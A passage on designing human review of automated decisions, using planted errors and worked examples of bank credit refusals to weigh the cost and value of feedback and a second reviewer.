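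An employer can let reviewers refuse without penalty and still give them feedback. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that people kept up their effort when they expected individual feedback, so an employer has good reason to tell each reviewer how she is doing. It should base the feedback on whether she was right, which it can check using planted errors and some decisions it knows to be sound.

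Planted errors can also show whether a second reviewer is worth having. Langer and colleagues have proposed measuring how many faulty outputs reviewers detect, and with two reviewers the organisation should record each verdict before either can see the other's. If each misses 40 of 100 planted errors and both miss the same 28, the second reviewer catches 12 that the first missed. With only 100 errors, the correlation between their misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The organisation doesn't need to know it precisely, though, because the second review is meant to catch what the first missed, and the number of errors both missed already measures that.

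The planted errors must include some that reviewers can't detect from the file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Otherwise, two reviewers who read the same file will look much better in the test than in practice.

A second reviewer who checks the facts in a file takes longer than one who only rereads it, but catches more errors, at nearly the same number of hours per error. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong. If rereading a file takes five minutes, rereading them all takes 83 hours and, at a correlation of 0.5, catches six errors that the first reviewer missed, or one for every 14 hours of work. Checking the entries with creditors and the applicant might take 15 minutes per file, or 250 hours in all, and would catch 16 of the missed errors, or one for every 16 hours. Including the errors the first reviewer caught, the bank would find 36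 of the 50 wrong refusals by rereading and 46 by checking.
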